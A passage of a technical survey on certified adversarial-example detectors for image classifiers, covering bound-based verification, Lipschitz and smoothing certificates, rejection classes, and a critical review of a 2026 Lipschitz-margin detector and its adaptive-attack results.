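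### The convex outer polytope

Wong and Kolter's method is tighter because it tracks how the units depend on the same inputs. Their "adversarial polytope" is the set of all final scores that input changes within ε can produce. This set has a complicated shape, so they enclose it in a larger convex set that is easier to search. If no point in the larger set gives a different label, none in the polytope does either.

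Only the ReLUs need an approximation. Suppose a unit's weighted sum, a, lies between ℓ and u. If ℓ is zero or more, the ReLU leaves a unchanged, and if u is zero or less, the output is always zero. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the true output follows a bent line, flat up to zero and then rising. The method replaces this line with the triangle whose corners are (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The output h can then take any value that satisfies

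h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

All these conditions are linear, so finding the smallest margin becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

In the example with a radius of 0.2, x₁ − x₂ is between 0.4 and 1.2, so h₁ needs no approximation. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.6, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8). The margin is therefore at least

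(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) = 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.6.

The lowest value of this expression is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4. The detector now accepts the input that interval bounds rejected.

| Lower bound on the margin | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.15 |
| Convex outer polytope | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.23 |
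| True minimum | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.30 |

The polytope method still causes some false alarms. A tutorial by Locus Lab, which developed the method, applies it to 12 points in a plane, using a network with 100 hidden units. The linear programme certified eight of the points. Three of the other four had a decision boundary running through the square of allowed changes around them. The fourth was safe, but the bound was too loose to prove it.

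Solving a linear programme with a variable for every unit is too slow for a large network. Wong and Kolter avoided solving it by using its dual, a companion problem in which any allowed solution gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. The calculation also needs the limits ℓ and u for every unit, which take the equivalent of one pass for each input value, plus another for each unit whose sign is uncertain. Wong and Kolter considered this completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

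### Exact verification

Exact methods remove the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. With a radius of 0.25, the polytope bound in the example is −0.05, which causes another false alarm. Only h₂ is uncertain, so a verifier can check its two cases separately. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is zero or more, the margin is 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves that the label cannot change.

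In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound for each case, splits the case in two if the bound is inconclusive, and stops when it has proved every case or found an input that changes the label. With k uncertain units, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases.

This growth is probably unavoidable in general. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists verifying ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. A label-changing input is easy to check once someone has found it, but unless P = NP, no method can always rule one out in time that grows only polynomially with the network. Wurm also cites a proof by Soltanalian that the problem stays hard when random noise is added to the network's weights. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method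 would.

These results concern the worst case, but exact verifiers solve many practical problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won the contest. This tool combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds that run on a graphics processor. The time limits for each set of problems could total up to six hours, for example 3.6 minutes for each of 100 problems. A delay of minutes per input could be acceptable for content waiting for a moderator, but it would be too long for a self-driving car.

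Some networks are hard to attack and also nearly impossible to certify. One example in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) is a network for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, trained on adversarial examples. It correctly labelled 72.41% of images under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A certify-or-reject detector with that time limit would reject almost every input, although the network's labels are fairly stable.

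Longer time limits seem to help little on networks that are easier to certify. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying the best CIFAR-10 networks from one training method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and did not change which networks were chosen as best.

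### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant gives a certificate with almost no extra computation. If the margin can fall by at most K per unit of change in the input, the label cannot change within a distance of margin/K. Once K is known, the detector needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the network. In practice, designers usually bound the constant L of the whole list of scores in the ℓ2 norm. As Brau and colleagues explain, the certified radius is then

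margin / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 is there because the top score can fall while the runner-up rises.

A large margin guarantees nothing unless the network's Lipschitz constant is bounded. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary was only about 0.07 from the image. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

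The usual way to bound the constant is to multiply the constants of the layers, which can give a large overestimate. In the two-unit example under ℓ∞, each hidden unit can change by at most 2 per unit of input change, and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the hidden units. The product is 4, which gives a certified radius of 0.6/4 = 0.15, the same as interval bounds. The true constant is 2, because the effects of x₁ on the two hidden units cancel when both are positive. Using the true constant gives 0.30, the exact distance to the boundary. In a network with many layers, overestimating by a factor of two at each layer would make the certified radius too small to be useful.

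Designers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1 and lose as little as possible when these constants are multiplied. Orthogonal matrices are suitable because they preserve the length of every change. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that these networks were limited to a modest size. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used a method that needs less computation to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

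Standard transformers do not fit this approach because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so there is no upper limit on how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Someone who already has a good classifier would usually have to replace it with a specially built one, although *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes a Lipschitz-based detector for existing classifiers.

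### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for any classifier, but the certificates apply to a new, smoothed classifier built from the original. The smoothed classifier labels an input x with the class that the original classifier is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. To estimate this label, we run the original classifier on many noisy copies of x and take the most common result.

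Suppose that the top class has probability p at x. However irregular the original classifier is, moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r can lower this probability no further than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability stays above one half, so the class stays on top, as long as r is less than

σΦ⁻¹(p).

This is the flat-boundary formula again. It only estimates the distance to the boundary for an ordinary classifier, but it is a lower bound on that distance for the smoothed classifier.

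The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives a typical procedure for CIFAR-10. The system first uses 100 noisy copies to choose the likely top class. It then labels another 10,000 copies and calculates a lower limit for p, using a method that sets the limit too high with probability at most 0.001. If the limit is below one half, the system abstains.

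These numbers limit both the radius and the speed. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius can be at most 0.80. Each certificate takes 10,100 runs of the classifier, compared with one for a Lipschitz bound.

A detector that uses smoothing has to output the smoothed classifier's label, because the original classifier's label can still change within the certified radius. An input that the detector should reject has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. If the system draws new noise each time, an attacker who can submit the same input thousands of times may eventually get it accepted.

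The original classifier also has to work well on noisy images. *Denoised smoothing* achieves this by removing noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models, best known for generating images, are very effective denoisers. Designers can therefore combine a ready-made denoiser with a ready-made classifier.

The method is much less suitable for ℓ∞ attacks on images. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than twice the largest radius in the example above. More noise would allow larger radii but would also make the images harder to classify.

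### False alarms on clean images

The detector applies the same rule to unaltered inputs, so its false alarm rate is the share of them that it cannot certify at radius ε. Researchers rarely publish this number. They usually report certified accuracy, the share of clean test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies. The two are related by

clean accuracy − certified accuracy ≤ false alarm rate ≤ 100% − certified accuracy.

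The lower limit counts the correctly classified images that have no certificate. The upper limit also counts every misclassified image, as if the detector rejected all of them. Wong and Kolter observed that misclassified digits tend to be closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, so the true rate is probably nearer the upper limit. Rejecting a misclassified image is often useful, even though this definition counts it as a false alarm.

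The detector's robust accuracy with detection equals the certified accuracy, because a guaranteed detector never accepts an input whose label was changed by an attack within ε. Adding the detector does not improve this score, because the certified classifier alone is already robust on the certified images. The benefit is that the operator learns, for each input, whether an attack within ε could have changed the label.

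In the 2018 conference version of their paper, Wong and Kolter showed experimentally that this kind of detector could work on small problems. They began with an ordinary MNIST network that misclassified 1.07% of clean digits. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the PGD attack raised its error rate to 81.68%, and the polytope method certified none of the digits that the network labelled correctly, so a detector based on this network would have been useless.

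They then trained a network to minimise the worst-case loss that their bounds allowed. Its clean error rate rose to 1.80%, but only 5.82% of digits were either misclassified or uncertified. They ran similar experiments on three other datasets:

| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Misclassified or uncertified | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 4.0–5.8% |
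| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% | 12.8–34.5% |
| Human activity recognition | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% | 14.1–21.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% | 20.3–40.7% |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives 42.09% instead of 40.67%.) Only the MNIST detector would have been practical. Training its network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Even so, Wong and Kolter knew of no larger network with a proof of robustness at the time.

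### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best current training methods for ℓ∞ certificates combine attacks with interval bounds. Part of the training loss measures how the network performs on adversarial examples, and part uses the worst case that interval bounds allow. Melis and colleagues also train the network to imitate the outputs of a more accurate network trained on adversarial examples. An exact verifier then checks the finished network.

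Networks trained with tighter bounds have consistently done worse than those trained with the loosest ones. Melis and colleagues cite research by Jovanović and others suggesting that tighter bounds make the loss function less smooth and therefore harder to minimise.

The table shows some of the best results published in 2026. The ℓ∞ results come from Melis and colleagues, and the ℓ2 results from Hu and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

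| Data | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 0.7–1.5% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 4.9–6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 14.1–34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 14.5–59.6% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 11.9–71.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0–18.3% |
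| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9–44.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8–58.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6–77.6% |

The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, an older network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Melis and colleagues' own network reached 35.84% in the same setting. Hu and colleagues used extra images from a diffusion model to train the CIFAR-10 network in the table, but not the ImageNet networks.

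The ℓ2 results look better partly because the changes are small. If an attacker spreads a change of ℓ2 length 36/255 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by only about two thirds of a brightness step, whereas an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps.

Besides raising false alarms, this approach lowers accuracy on clean images. SortNet labels 54.84% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an ordinary network can reach about 95%. With protection at 8/255, the label is both correct and accepted by the detector for about 40 of every 100 clean images.

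Certified accuracy improved unevenly between 2025 and 2026. The best results on CIFAR-10 in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark of ℓ∞ training methods, were 64.41% at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues raised these figures by 0.67 and 0.43 percentage points. On ImageNet with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rose from 40.7% for BRONet, a 2025 network, to 41.2%. The gain was larger at a radius of 1, where Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from an earlier network's 14.2% to 22.4%.

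Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based training has stalled at larger radii. After they tuned the original 2018 method properly, it remained competitive with its successors at 8/255. They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on their test images, and that tuning on separate images always gave worse results. A detector in use would therefore probably raise more false alarms than the published accuracies imply.

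Better verifiers would not remove most of these false alarms. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues' network labels 79.21% of all clean images correctly. The verifier certifies 65.08% of all clean images, AutoAttack finds a successful change for another 10.8%, and the remaining 3.3% are undecided. At 8/255, the attack succeeds on 17.0% and 0.9% are undecided. Most of the correctly labelled images that the detector rejects therefore have an input with a different label within ε, and even an exact verifier with unlimited time would have to reject them. Reducing these false alarms requires a network with fewer boundaries near clean images, or a different way of deciding what to reject, such as training the network with a rejection class.

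## Reducing the false alarms of guaranteed detectors

Some designers have tried to reduce false alarms by training the network with a rejection class, so that it learns which inputs to reject. Others keep an existing network and replace the proof with a quick estimate of how fast its scores change near the input.

### Training with a rejection class

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) added a rejection class to the classifier's ordinary classes. The system rejects an input if this class has the highest score.

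To see why this could help, suppose two classes meet at a point on a line. A certify-or-reject detector has to reject everything within ε of that point, a strip 2ε wide. If a rejection class fills the space between the two classes, a strip ε wide is enough, because no change smaller than ε can then turn an accepted input of one class into an accepted input of the other. The guarantee then doesn't cover originals inside the strip, but the system would reject those anyway. Certifying an ordinary classifier at ε/2 produces the same narrower strip, with the same exception. Training a rejection class can also move the strip to where there are few clean images.

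For a test image with true class y, let s_y be the score of the true class, s_a the score of the rejection class and s_k the score of a wrong class k. The image counts as certified if

max(s_y, s_a) ≥ s_k

for every wrong class k, at every point within ε of the image. An ordinary robustness certificate requires s_y ≥ s_k, which is stricter.

The maximum makes this condition harder to check, because the true class may score higher at some points and the rejection class at others. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, use the fact that a weighted average of two scores is never above the larger one. The condition therefore holds if a weighted average of s_y and s_a, with fixed weights, stays above s_k throughout the region.

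As an example, suppose the attacker controls a number t between −1 and 1, with

s_y − s_k = 0.1 + 0.3t and s_a − s_k = 0.1 − 0.3t.

The true class scores 0.2 below the wrong class at t = −1, and the rejection class scores 0.2 below it at t = 1, so neither outscores the wrong class everywhere. But the average of their two scores is always 0.1 above the wrong class's score, so the wrong class never has the highest score.

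Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_robust + λ₁ L_reject + λ₂ L_clean.

L_clean is the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which is high when the network mislabels or rejects them. L_robust is the highest loss that any change within ε can cause when only the true class counts as correct. L_reject is also a worst case, but for each altered image it takes the smaller of two losses, one for giving the true class and one for rejecting, so either response is acceptable. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three losses. Computing the exact worst cases would take too long during training, so the method uses upper limits from interval bounds.

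An evaluator computes the certificates in advance, on test images with known labels. In use, the network runs once per input, which takes much less computation than attempting a proof. But the system is not a guaranteed detector, because the guarantee covers only altered versions of images that meet the condition, and an operator who receives a new input cannot tell whether its original did. The operator could instead try to prove that every point within ε of the received input gets either the same label or a rejection. If the proof succeeds, the same is true of the original, since it is one of those points.

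The table shows CIFAR-10 results for networks with and without rejection classes. The certified error is the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove the condition. The verifier used interval bounds for all certified errors except those in brackets, which come from β-CROWN, a tighter verifier that uses branch and bound.

| ℓ∞ radius | Rejection classes | Clean error | Certified error |
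|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | None | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | One | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several | 56.72% | 61.45% (57.55%) |
| 16/255 | None | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | One | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several | 66.25% | 64.57% (62.81%) |

At 8/255, adding one rejection class lowered the certified error by 4.8 percentage points but raised the clean error by 5.1 points. At 16/255, it lowered the certified error by 10.2 points and the clean error by 2.6 points. On MNIST with a radius of 0.4, Baharlouei and colleagues report that one rejection class reduced the PGD attack's success rate from 6.68% to 4.15% but raised the clean error from 2.27% to 4.74%.

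The certified errors are misleadingly low, because an image that the network always rejects, even when clean, satisfies the condition. At 16/255 with several rejection classes, the clean error is 66.25%, but β-CROWN failed to certify only 62.81% of the images. The network must either label a certified image correctly or reject it when clean, so at least 3.4% of the test images count as certified even though the network rejects them when clean. The actual false alarm rate could be much higher, since the published clean errors don't separate rejections from wrong labels. Robust accuracy with detection excludes such images, so it can be at most 33.75% here, the share of clean images that the network labels correctly.

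For the same reason, the β-CROWN result at 8/255 is hard to compare with those of ordinary certified networks. The network with rejection classes certifies 42.45% of images, compared with 40.39% for SortNet, the best ordinary network at that radius in the previous section. But it labels only 43.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 54.84% for SortNet.

### Several rejection classes

Adversarial examples can lie on more than one side of the clean data, and a single rejection class may not catch them all. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. A third of the points are clean and cluster around 0, and the rest are adversarial and cluster around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layer and one rejection class can split the line at only one point, so it misses one adversarial cluster and misclassifies about 34% of the points. With two rejection classes, it can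 split the line at both −5 and 5, which reduces the error to about 0.5%.

A network could also combine several rejection scores into one by adding a layer that takes their maximum, but the extra layer loosens the interval bounds. In a small demonstration with 400 points, the verifier failed on 13 points for a two-layer network with two rejection classes and on 21 points for the equivalent three-layer network with one rejection class.

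Adding rejection classes doesn't always help, because training can make several of them reject the same inputs. In the example with points on a line, both cuts can settle near 5, where no small adjustment improves the result. Baharlouei and colleagues saw this problem in shallow networks on CIFAR-10, where four rejection classes worked best and ten did worse than one. They added a penalty for any rejection class that contributes too little to the certificates. With it, any number of rejection classes from 4 to 20 worked about equally well, and they recommend using as many rejection classes as ordinary ones.

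The paper reports that using several rejection classes instead of one raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5 points. In its table, a gain that large appears only when the network with several rejection classes uses β-CROWN and the network with one does not. When both use interval bounds, the gain is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255.

Rejecting inputs also has a theoretical limit. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that when a two-class classifier may decline to answer, greater robustness means worse performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses which inputs to reject. Their experiments on MNIST suggest that the same trade-off exists with more classes. The improvement in both errors at 16/255 doesn't contradict this, because it is a difference between two separately trained networks,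 and the one without a rejection class may have trained badly.

### Limiting false alarms instead of misses

CTT, the 2020 detector by Shumailov and colleagues, guarantees no false alarms rather than no missed attacks. Such a guarantee depends on knowing what clean inputs look like, and a defender has only a sample of them. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of CTT, which rejected 1.1% and 1.6% of clean MNIST digits and 3.0% and 6.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the guarantee cannot have covered every clean test image.

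The attacker's radius affects the detection rates but not these false alarm rates. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.01, the two versions caught only 16.6% and 24.3% of successful PGD examples. At 0.02, they caught 49.9% and 70.3%. Small changes are therefore the hardest for CTT to detect, whereas a detector that guarantees no misses raises the fewest false alarms when it covers only small changes, because fewer clean images lie that close to a boundary.

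### The Lipschitz-margin inequality

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a detector for deployed classifiers that the defender cannot retrain. It is based on the observation that a small change cannot move an input from far on one side of a decision boundary to far on the other.

Let m(x) be the margin of the original and m(x′) the margin of the altered input, each measured for the class that the network predicts there. Suppose the original's label is cat and the altered input's label is dog. The cat score leads by at least m(x) before the change, and the dog score leads by at least m(x′) after it, so the difference between the two scores has moved by at least m(x) + m(x′). If the network's list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, the difference between any two scores can move by at most √2 · L per unit of change. For every label-changing input within ε, therefore,

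m(x) + m(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

In the two-pixel example from the first section, the cat picture has a margin of 0.2 and its altered version, labelled dog, has a margin of 0.04, for a sum of 0.24. The change has length 0.085 and L is 4, so the limit is about 0.48.

A detector has access only to the received input, so it can't compute m(x). The safe assumption is that m(x) could be as low as zero. The exact test then rejects the input if its margin is at most √2 · L · ε.

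This is the certify-or-reject rule again, because dividing both sides by √2 · L gives a test of whether the certified radius, margin/(√2 · L), is at most ε. The inequality proves that the rule misses nothing, but it doesn't reduce false alarms.

The inequality allows fewer false alarms if the defender offers a weaker guarantee. If the guarantee covers only original inputs that the detector would accept, the threshold can be halved. Similarly, a certified radius of ε/2 is then enough.

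### Why the exact test seemed to do better

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report far fewer false alarms for their exact test than for the certified-radius rule. They compared the two on SortNet, using CIFAR-10 images:

| ℓ2 radius ε | False alarms, certified-radius rule | False alarms, exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 95.0% |

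Both rules detected 100% of the successful attacks. At ε = 0.3, the exact test appears to cut false alarms almost by half.

These columns would be identical if the two rules used the same network, images and constants. The certified-radius rule rejects 59.0% of clean images at ε = 0.3, and the exact test rejects 58.5% at ε = 0.5, so the certified-radius rule seems to use a threshold about 1.7 times as high as the exact test's.

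A difference in norms could explain part of this. SortNet's certificate in the previous section was for the ℓ∞ norm. If each score can change by at most 1 per unit of ℓ∞ change, the gap between two scores can change by up to 2 per unit, so the correct factor in the threshold is 2. The factor is still 2 for an ℓ2 radius, because a change of ℓ2 length ε can alter a single pixel by ε. If the certified-radius rule used 2 and the exact test used √2, the thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1.4.

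This would not explain the whole gap. By interpolation in the table, a threshold 1.4 times as high would raise the exact test's false alarm rate at ε = 0.3 from 31.5% to about 48%, still well below 59.0%. The rest could come from different test images or different versions of the network. Zhang and colleagues do not state which constant the certified-radius rule used.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. If the correct factor is 2, a test with √2 accepts some inputs that it should reject, and the 31.5% no longer comes with a proof. The 100% detection rate doesn't show that √2 is enough, because an attack could get past the lower threshold only by starting from an image with a very small margin and driving two scores apart at close to the maximum rate, which ordinary attacks may rarely do.

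The comparison with randomized smoothing has a different problem. On VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a smoothing detector caught only 53.0% of attacks at ε = 0.1. But the attacks targeted the original classifier, and the system returned that classifier's label. Smoothing protects only the smoothed label, so we can infer little from this result about how well smoothing works when used correctly.

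### Approximations for ordinary networks

Nobody has a useful Lipschitz constant for a typical pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local constant around each received input z, in the following steps:

1. Record the class that the network predicts for z.
2. Run a ten-step gradient attack from z, staying within ε and stopping if the label changes. Call the result z′.
3. Measure the margin of the recorded class at both points. At z′ it is negative if the label has changed.
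4. Estimate the local constant as L′ = (m(z) − m(z′)) / (√2 · ε).
5. Reject z if m(z) + m(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

(The published formula for L′ divides by the larger of ε and the distance from z to z′. The attack never goes further than ε, so this is always ε.)

Substituting the formula for L′ turns the right-hand side into m(z) − m(z′), so the test becomes m(z′) ≤ 0 and no longer contains the estimated Lipschitz constant. This test, which the paper calls D_Adv, rejects an input exactly when the defender's own attack brings the margin to zero or below, meaning that another class scores at least as high as the originally predicted one.

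Running the defender's attack on an input is still a sensible test, because an adversarial example always has a label change within ε for the attack to find, namely its original. But the test accepts the input when the attack finds no label change, so a weak attack causes misses rather than the false alarms that a certify-or-reject detector produces.

Whenever the attack test raises a false alarm, it has found an input within ε of the image at which another class ties or wins. A detector with a full guarantee would also have to reject that image, so it could not have a lower false alarm rate on the same network. On VGG16, the test raised false alarms on 15.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.05, 29.5% at 0.1, 74.8% at 0.3 and 92.7% at 0.5. It detected 100% of the attacks in the main comparison at each of these radii. A detector with a full guarantee could get below 92.7% at ε = 0.5 only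 if the network were changed.

At larger radii, the attack test rejects fewer clean images than the guarantee would require. On ImageNet at ε = 0.5, it rejected 34.4% of clean images, but a stronger attack with 100 steps changed the labels of 46.6%. The test therefore raises fewer false alarms partly because it misses some nearby decision boundaries.

The second approximation, D_lc, adds a search in the opposite direction. Starting from z, it takes ten steps that raise the margin of the predicted class and calls the endpoint the local centroid, z̃. It estimates L′ from the margins at z̃ and z′ and the distance between them, then rejects z if

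‖z̃ − z‖ ≥ (m(z̃) + m(z′)) / (√2 · L′) − ε.

The idea is that an input close to a boundary is farther from its centroid. If the defender's attack has changed the label, m(z′) is negative, and the right-hand side is at most the larger of zero and the distance from z̃ to z′ minus ε. By the triangle inequality, this bound cannot exceed the distance from z̃ to z. The centroid test therefore rejects everything the attack test rejects, as long as both use the same z′ and the margin at z̃ is positive. It may also reject some inputs whose label the attack failed to change. On VGG16, the two tests had nearly the same false alarm rates, for example 29.5% and 29.9% at ε = 0.1.

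The paper reports some of these results inconsistently. An appendix gives the attack test's detection rate on CIFAR-10 as 69–96%, while the tables for VGG16 show at least 98.8% for every attack. The discussion also gives the fully certified detector's false alarm rate on SortNet at ε = 0.5 as 35–41%, but that range is for the two approximations, and the table lists 58.5% for the exact test.

### Comparison with another attack-based detector

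On ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compared their tests with A²D, a detector that measures how much change an attack needs to alter an input's label. A²D flags inputs that need unusually little. The results for the centroid test were:

| ℓ2 radius ε | Centroid test: detected | Centroid test: false alarms | A²D: detected | A²D: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
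| 0.1 | 100.0% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

At attack radii of 0.1 and 0.3, the centroid test catches more attacks than A²D and raises fewer false alarms. At 0.5 and 1.0, it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so the table doesn't show which is better at those radii. The comparison also favours the centroid test because the test adjusts to the attack's radius in each row, while A²D uses the same threshold throughout.

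These radii are small for images of this size. In an ordinary image file with 150,528 pixel values, an attacker limited to an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 can change at most 650 of the values by one brightness step each. A false alarm rate of 3.6% is low enough for some uses, but the protection covers only very slight changes.

False alarms are much more common for ℓ∞ attacks. On VGG16 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the centroid test detected 100% of attacks but also rejected 90.5% of clean images. The certified network of Melis and colleagues had an implied false alarm rate of at most 34.9% at the same radius, though it also mislabels about a fifth of clean images.

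The tests are faster than randomized smoothing but still slow for some applications. On one graphics processor, an ImageNet image took 0.19 seconds with the attack test, 0.42 seconds with the centroid test and 3.76 seconds with smoothing. Zhang and colleagues say that only tens of milliseconds are available in a self-driving car.

### Moving the boundaries away

Adversarial training reduced false alarms far more than any change to the test. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on PGD examples with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At that radius, the centroid test's false alarm rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the test still caught 99.6% of PGD attacks. The attack test's false alarm rate fell from 92.7% to 29.8%.

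The attack test rejects an image when its own attack succeeds, so this improvement just means that adversarial training made the network harder to attack. The defender also has to retrain the network, which gives up the main advantage of a detector for existing classifiers. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images too, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the new network's clean accuracy, so the size of any drop is unclear.

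The attack test also missed more attacks on the retrained network when the radius was small. At ε = 0.05, it detected 92.0% of them, compared with 100% on the original network, while the centroid test detected 99.0%.

Training with Gaussian noise helped less. At ε = 0.5 on the noise-trained network, the attack test rejected 43.9% of clean images and the centroid test rejected 51.5%.

### What the certified share measures

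Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection:

- **Fully certified:** a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network guarantees that the detector rejects every label-changing input within ε.
- **Conditionally certified:** the local estimate L′ is high enough for a particular adversarial example to prove that the detector rejects it.
- **Empirical:** the detector rejected an adversarial example in an experiment, but L′ was too low for a proof.

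On VGG16, between 62% and 83% of successful adversarial examples were conditionally certified (reported as "cert%"), depending on the radius and the test. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the share was 64–80% for the centroid test.

For the attack test, the condition for an original x and its altered version x′ is

L′ ≥ (m(x) + m(x′)) / (√2 · ‖x − x′‖).

A deployed system cannot check the condition because the right-hand side depends on the original image, which the defender never sees. A researcher who made the adversarial example can check it afterwards.

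The condition proves very little, even for the researcher. Unlike a robustness certificate, it covers only a single altered input, and calculating L′ for that input requires running the defender's attack on it, which already shows whether the detector rejects it.

The certified share also varies with the attack, which should not happen if the guarantee covers all attacks. On VGG16 at ε = 0.1, the attack test's certified share was 76.4% under an ordinary gradient attack and 9.0% under an adaptive one. Running several searches and keeping the highest L′ raised the share under the adaptive attack to 98.0%, but this version rejected 2.0 percentage points more clean images and took about two and a half times as long.

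### The adaptive attack

The adaptive attack uses 100 optimisation steps to search within ε for the wrongly labelled input with the largest margin. This is a reasonable way to attack the exact test, which rejects inputs with small margins. On CIFAR-10, both approximate tests still caught every successful adversarial example.

On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the attack test detected 87.4% of the successful adaptive examples, compared with 99.5% of ordinary ones. The adaptive attack both changed the label and escaped this test on 1.8% of all images at that radius, and on 2.8% at both ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.5. For the centroid test, this share was never above 0.9%.

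Against the approximate tests, however, an attacker gains more from making the defender's search fail than from a large margin. The attack test accepts an input when the defender's ten-step search fails to change its label, so a well-informed attacker would look for a wrongly labelled input where that search gets stuck, for example because the gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction. The same input would also give a low L′, the estimate of the local constant, because the search determines L′ too. The adaptive attack raises the margin but does not try to lower L′.

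Every miss on ImageNet was a failure of the defender's search, since the original image was within ε and had a different label. The attacker was not trying to cause these failures. An attack that targets the search could do at least as well, and possibly much better, so the low evasion rates are weak evidence that the tests would detect inputs from an attacker who knows how they work.

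## Building a sensitivity check

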